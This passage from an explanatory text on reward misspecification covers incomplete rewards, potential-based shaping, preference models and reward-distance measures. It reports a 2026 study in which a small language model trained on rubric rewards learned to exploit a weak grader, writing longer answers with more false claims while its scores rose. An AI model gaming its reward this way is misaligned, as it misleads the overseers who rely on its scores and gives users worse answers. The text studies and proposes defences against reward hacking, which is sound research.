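Losses can also be unlimited. Suppose speed x and safety y can add up to at most 2, and the designer's utility is −e⁻ˣ − e⁻ʸ. Utility is highest, at about −0.74, when both are 1. An agent rewarded only for speed keeps trading safety for speed. Utility falls to about −20 when speed is 5 and safety is −3, and to about −2,981 when speed is 10 and safety is −8. The loss stops growing only if safety has a minimum.

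Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives a condition under which every incomplete reward has this effect. The condition is that, for each utility level u, the feasible states with utility of at least u form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, any large enough change to the world must be either impossible or bad. Optimising any incomplete reward then eventually pushes utility down to any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. If the designer's utility were x + y instead, the condition would fail, because the agent could trade safety for speed indefinitely without changing the total.

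The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that attributes compete. If better sensors make a vehicle both faster and safer, a reward for speed may improve safety too. The model also lets the agent optimise indefinitely and does not estimate when the harm begins. In the recommendation example, stopping early would have avoided the harm.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies. One is to require the agent to leave the omitted attributes unchanged, so that any increase in a well-chosen reward is an increase in utility. They acknowledge that this is hard when the designer can't list those attributes. The other is to update the reward regularly. If the agent wastes no resources, the designer can increase utility by always rewarding the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the utility gained per unit of resources. At the start of the recommendation example, the sensitivity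 is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and 0.07 for the other two attributes. When all four attributes reach 5, each has a sensitivity of 0.1, and the designer should stop.

Another result in the paper is that combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state. At each update, the designer rewards only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the agent holds the others fixed. But the designer must know how much every attribute currently matters, including those that were too hard to measure in the first place, and the agent must change the world slowly enough for the designer to keep up. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites the paper among several that discuss limiting how strongly agents optimise.

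### Rubric rewards under optimisation

Recent experiments with rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria, show both measurement errors and omissions. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, to answer medical and scientific questions. A weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, scored the answers in some runs, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, scored them in others. Three more capable language models then checked the scores against the same rubrics.

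With the weak grader, the reward kept rising while the score from the three checkers levelled off. Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met since the previous checkpoint and measured the share that all three checkers rejected. This share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

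The graders accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for claims that the answer only implied, and accepted a related idea in place of the required one. The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes, but the mix was almost the same and changed little during training. Evidently the model only had to repeat its old tricks more often.

A stronger grader did not solve the problem of omissions from the rubric. When the three checkers used the rubric, they preferred the answers of the medical model trained with this grader on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's completeness improved by 1.07, but its conciseness fell by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85.

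The rubrics' weights may explain this. About 90% of the weight was on criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was on avoiding faults or being correct. During training, the share of the first kind of criterion that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the second fell slightly. The model also wrote longer answers with more false claims. It is far easier for a designer to list the facts an answer should include than all the ways it could mislead.

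This evidence is limited, partly because the checkers were language models, and people might rate completeness more highly. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained only one model per setting, and they say they haven't shown that the imbalance in the weights caused the decline. On HealthBench, a separate medical test with criteria written by physicians, the model trained with the stronger grader kept improving. But HealthBench has a similar bias, with 76% of its weight on things an answer should contain, so it may miss the same faults.

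During training, a model can also learn to exploit the fact, noted earlier, that a weighted sum lets minor criteria make up for a missed essential one. Suppose a critical criterion is worth 5 points but the model can meet it only 10% of the time, while an easy one is worth 3 points and the model can meet it 90% of the time. Working on the critical criterion earns 0.5 points on average, and working on the easy one earns 2.7. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) regards learning to compensate this way as reward hacking. One alternative it discusses is to give credit for a group of criteria only if the answer meets all of them.

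*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports that quality on unfamiliar prompts rises and then falls as training on a rubric continues, much like the utility in the earlier table. Its remedy is to score a random selection of the criteria each time. This makes it harder for the model to rely on any one criterion, but the method can't penalise a fault that none of the criteria cover.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning signal that needs no outside grader. They let the model see the rubric while it answers, then measure how likely it would have been to write the same answers without it. In every run, this likelihood and the checkers' score peaked within 100 training steps of each other. A designer can use the signal to decide when to stop training, but because it follows a score based on the rubric, it may not detect problems the rubric omits.

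### Targets that already include the future

A reward can also fail when it matches every target exactly. Suppose a robot is at a customer's door with a parcel. If it attempts the delivery, it has a 0.9 probability of succeeding, for a utility of 1, and otherwise drops the parcel, for a utility of 0. The task ends either way, so being at the door has an expected utility of 0.9.

If the designer uses this figure, 0.9, as the reward for each turn at the door, the robot never delivers the parcel. Waiting earns another 0.9 every turn, and attempting the delivery ends these rewards. Even if each turn counts only 0.9 times as much as the one before, waiting forever is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9, while an immediate attempt is worth 0.9 for being at the door plus an average of 0.9 for the delivery, or 1.8 in total.

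A state's value is the total reward expected from that state onwards. The designer's mistake is to give the agent this forecast as a reward on every turn.

The designer can avoid this by rewarding changes in value. The reward is then 0 for waiting, 0.1 for a successful delivery, and −0.9 for dropping the parcel. Over a whole run, these rewards add up to the final utility minus the initial 0.9, so they rank finished runs correctly. However, the average reward for an attempt is also 0, so the robot has no reason to stop waiting unless discounting breaks the tie.

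The general method is potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. The designer keeps the original reward u and adds a term for each step from state s to state s′:

r = u + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

γ is the discount factor, and the potential Φ can be any function of the state, such as an estimate of its value. For the robot, u is 1 for a delivery and 0 otherwise, and Φ is 0.9 at the door and 0 once the task is over. With γ = 0.9, each turn of waiting gives a reward of 0.9 · 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.09, and an attempt gives 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 on average, so the robot attempts the delivery at once.

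The added terms cancel over a run, like the changes in the previous section that demonstrations can't reveal. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) writes out the sum:

Σ γᵗ(γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)) = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential is 0 when the task ends, the total is −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does, so the best policy stays the same. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that single steps around a loop may still earn a positive amount, but no agent can raise its total by looping. It adds that, apart from changes to the reward's zero point and unit, this is the only kind of term depending on single steps that is sure to preserve the best policies when nothing else is known about the task.

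Errors in the potential cancel too. If the designer had estimated the door's value at 0.5 instead of 0.9, an attempt would earn 0.4 on average and waiting forever would earn −0.5. The difference is still 0.9, as under the original reward. But shaping doesn't correct errors in u, such as overrating a rare final outcome.

Shaping can also make learning harder even though it preserves the best policy. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* describes an agent that must reach a goal without stepping into lava, which ends the run. The potential is the agent's negative distance from the goal, scaled to be −0.5 halfway across. From there, the best step forward earns at most 0.12 from shaping, while a step into lava earns 0.5 because the potential jumps to 0. An agent that hasn't yet learned to look ahead may therefore prefer stepping into the lava.

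### Preferences about decisions

People can introduce the same confusion when they compare clips of behaviour. The usual Bradley-Terry fit assumes that they judge each clip by its partial return, the total reward earned within it. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2022) gives a counterexample with two cars. One is speeding towards a brick wall when its clip ends, and the other starts in danger but escapes with a scrape. The first car has the higher partial return because it hasn't crashed yet, but most people would probably prefer the second.

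Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its regret, which here means how far the behaviour in the clip falls short of the best available. If actions have certain results,

regret = V(start) − (reward within the clip + V(end))

where V is the value of a state. The chance of preferring one clip to another is then a logistic function of the difference in regret.

Knox and colleagues tested this with a game in which a van crosses a grid to make a delivery. Participants learned the rules by playing, and then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The average loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the partial return model and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the answers people actually gave. The regret model did better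 than the partial return model, but neither predicted individual answers well.

The rewards fitted with the regret model also led to better behaviour when there were few comparisons. With more comparisons, both models produced nearly optimal policies, although the regret model's were usually slightly better. These results come from one simple game whose rewards the participants had been taught, so they are limited evidence about how people judge more complicated behaviour.

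The two models also differ in what we can learn from them about risk. Suppose a gamble wins 11 or loses 10 with equal chances, and the safe option gives 0. Someone who consistently judges clips by their rewards, as the partial return model assumes, prefers winning to the safe option and the safe option to losing. Their preferences are the same if the prize is 9, although the gamble is then a bad choice. Someone who judges by regret prefers the gamble when the prize is 11, even in clips where it loses, and the safe option when the prize is 9. With unlimited comparisons of every kind, the regret model always identifies the best policies, while the partial return model may not.

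A follow-up paper, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023), examines what happens if people judge by regret but the designer assumes they judge by partial return. The fit then recovers each action's advantage, which is 0 for the best action in a state and negative for any other. For the robot at the door, the advantages are 0 for an attempt and −0.09 for waiting. These equal its average rewards under shaping, so using exact advantages as rewards is harmless.

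Fitted advantages are approximate, and comparing clips of equal length doesn't determine their zero point. If the fit adds 0.2 to both of the robot's advantages, the robot gets a reward of 0.2 for attempting the delivery and 0.11 for each turn it waits. Waiting forever is then worth 1.1, so the robot never delivers. If it instead picked the action with the highest advantage, without adding up future advantages, it would still attempt the delivery.

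Knox and colleagues compared these two uses of the fitted advantages in 1,080 runs on small grid worlds, with simulated preferences. The results differed in only 75 runs. As they had predicted, the direction of the difference in 73 of these depended on whether the agent could earn a positive total by going round a loop. They recommend that the clips people compare include zero-reward steps after the end of the task. This brings the best action's fitted advantage closer to 0, but not all the way.

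The confusion matters less for most language models, because developers treat each whole answer as a single action and ignore later turns of the conversation. The answer with the highest reward is then also the one with the highest advantage. The confusion could matter more if a developer used such a reward to train a model over a whole conversation, because the model might learn to prolong the exchange or end it too soon.

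### Measures that track behaviour more closely

Mean squared error can be high for a harmless difference between rewards, such as a shaping term, and low for a disastrous one. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) proposes an alternative called EPIC. It first converts each reward to a standard form in which shaping has no effect. It then measures the correlation ρ between the two converted rewards and calculates

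distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance runs from 0 to 1. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that it doesn't change if someone rescales a reward, adds a constant or adds a shaping term. A small distance also limits the regret of the policy best for the fitted reward.

For the three outcomes at the start of this section, the correlation between reward and utility is −0.25 if each outcome counts equally. The EPIC distance is then 0.79, which correctly indicates a serious problem. If each outcome is instead weighted by how often it appears in the data, the distance is only 0.37. EPIC avoids some faults of average error, but the designer must still decide how much each case should count.

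*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that the conversion to standard form evaluates the fitted reward on steps unlike any in its training data, where its values may be inaccurate. A large distance may then reflect errors on steps that could never happen.

*STARC* (2023) describes a family of distance measures with a stronger guarantee. They give both upper and lower limits on the worst-case regret, so two rewards rank policies similarly if and only if the distance between them is small. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) explains how to compute one of these measures by removing differences that don't affect the ranking of policies, scaling both rewards to the same length, and halving the distance between them. A result near 0 means the rewards rank policies in almost the same order, and a result near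 1 means almost the opposite order.

A designer can't use either kind of measure directly to judge how good a new reward is, because both compare it with the true reward, which the designer doesn't know. The measures are mainly useful for testing a fitting method on tasks where researchers have chosen the true reward.

### How likely the worst cases are

The theorems show that a close fit can lead to terrible behaviour, but not how often it does. *STARC* says that its definition of regret is fairly strong and that a weaker one might allow more permissive measures. In experiments, the EPIC distance between a fitted reward and the true one predicted how well agents trained on the fitted reward would do, even in new environments. In the 2023 study by Knox and colleagues, mistaking advantages for rewards made no difference in 93% of runs.

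The chance of a bad case also depends on how hard the agent searches. If overrated answers make up 0.1% of a model's outputs, picking the best of 16 answers has a 1.6% chance of finding one, while picking the best of 1,000 has a 63% chance. A reward that works well in a mild test can therefore fail under stronger optimisation. Failures also occur outside constructed examples. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs, judges who didn't see the rubric preferred the original model.

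Strong optimisation does make some errors easier to find. With the weakest penalty in the earlier table, 94% of the agent's outputs are disasters, so a designer who judged ten of them would almost certainly notice the problem and could refit the reward with those cases included. This works only if the designer can recognise a bad outcome and testing the agent does no lasting harm. The reward must also have an attribute that distinguishes the disaster from the good outcome, or no choice of weights will correct the error.
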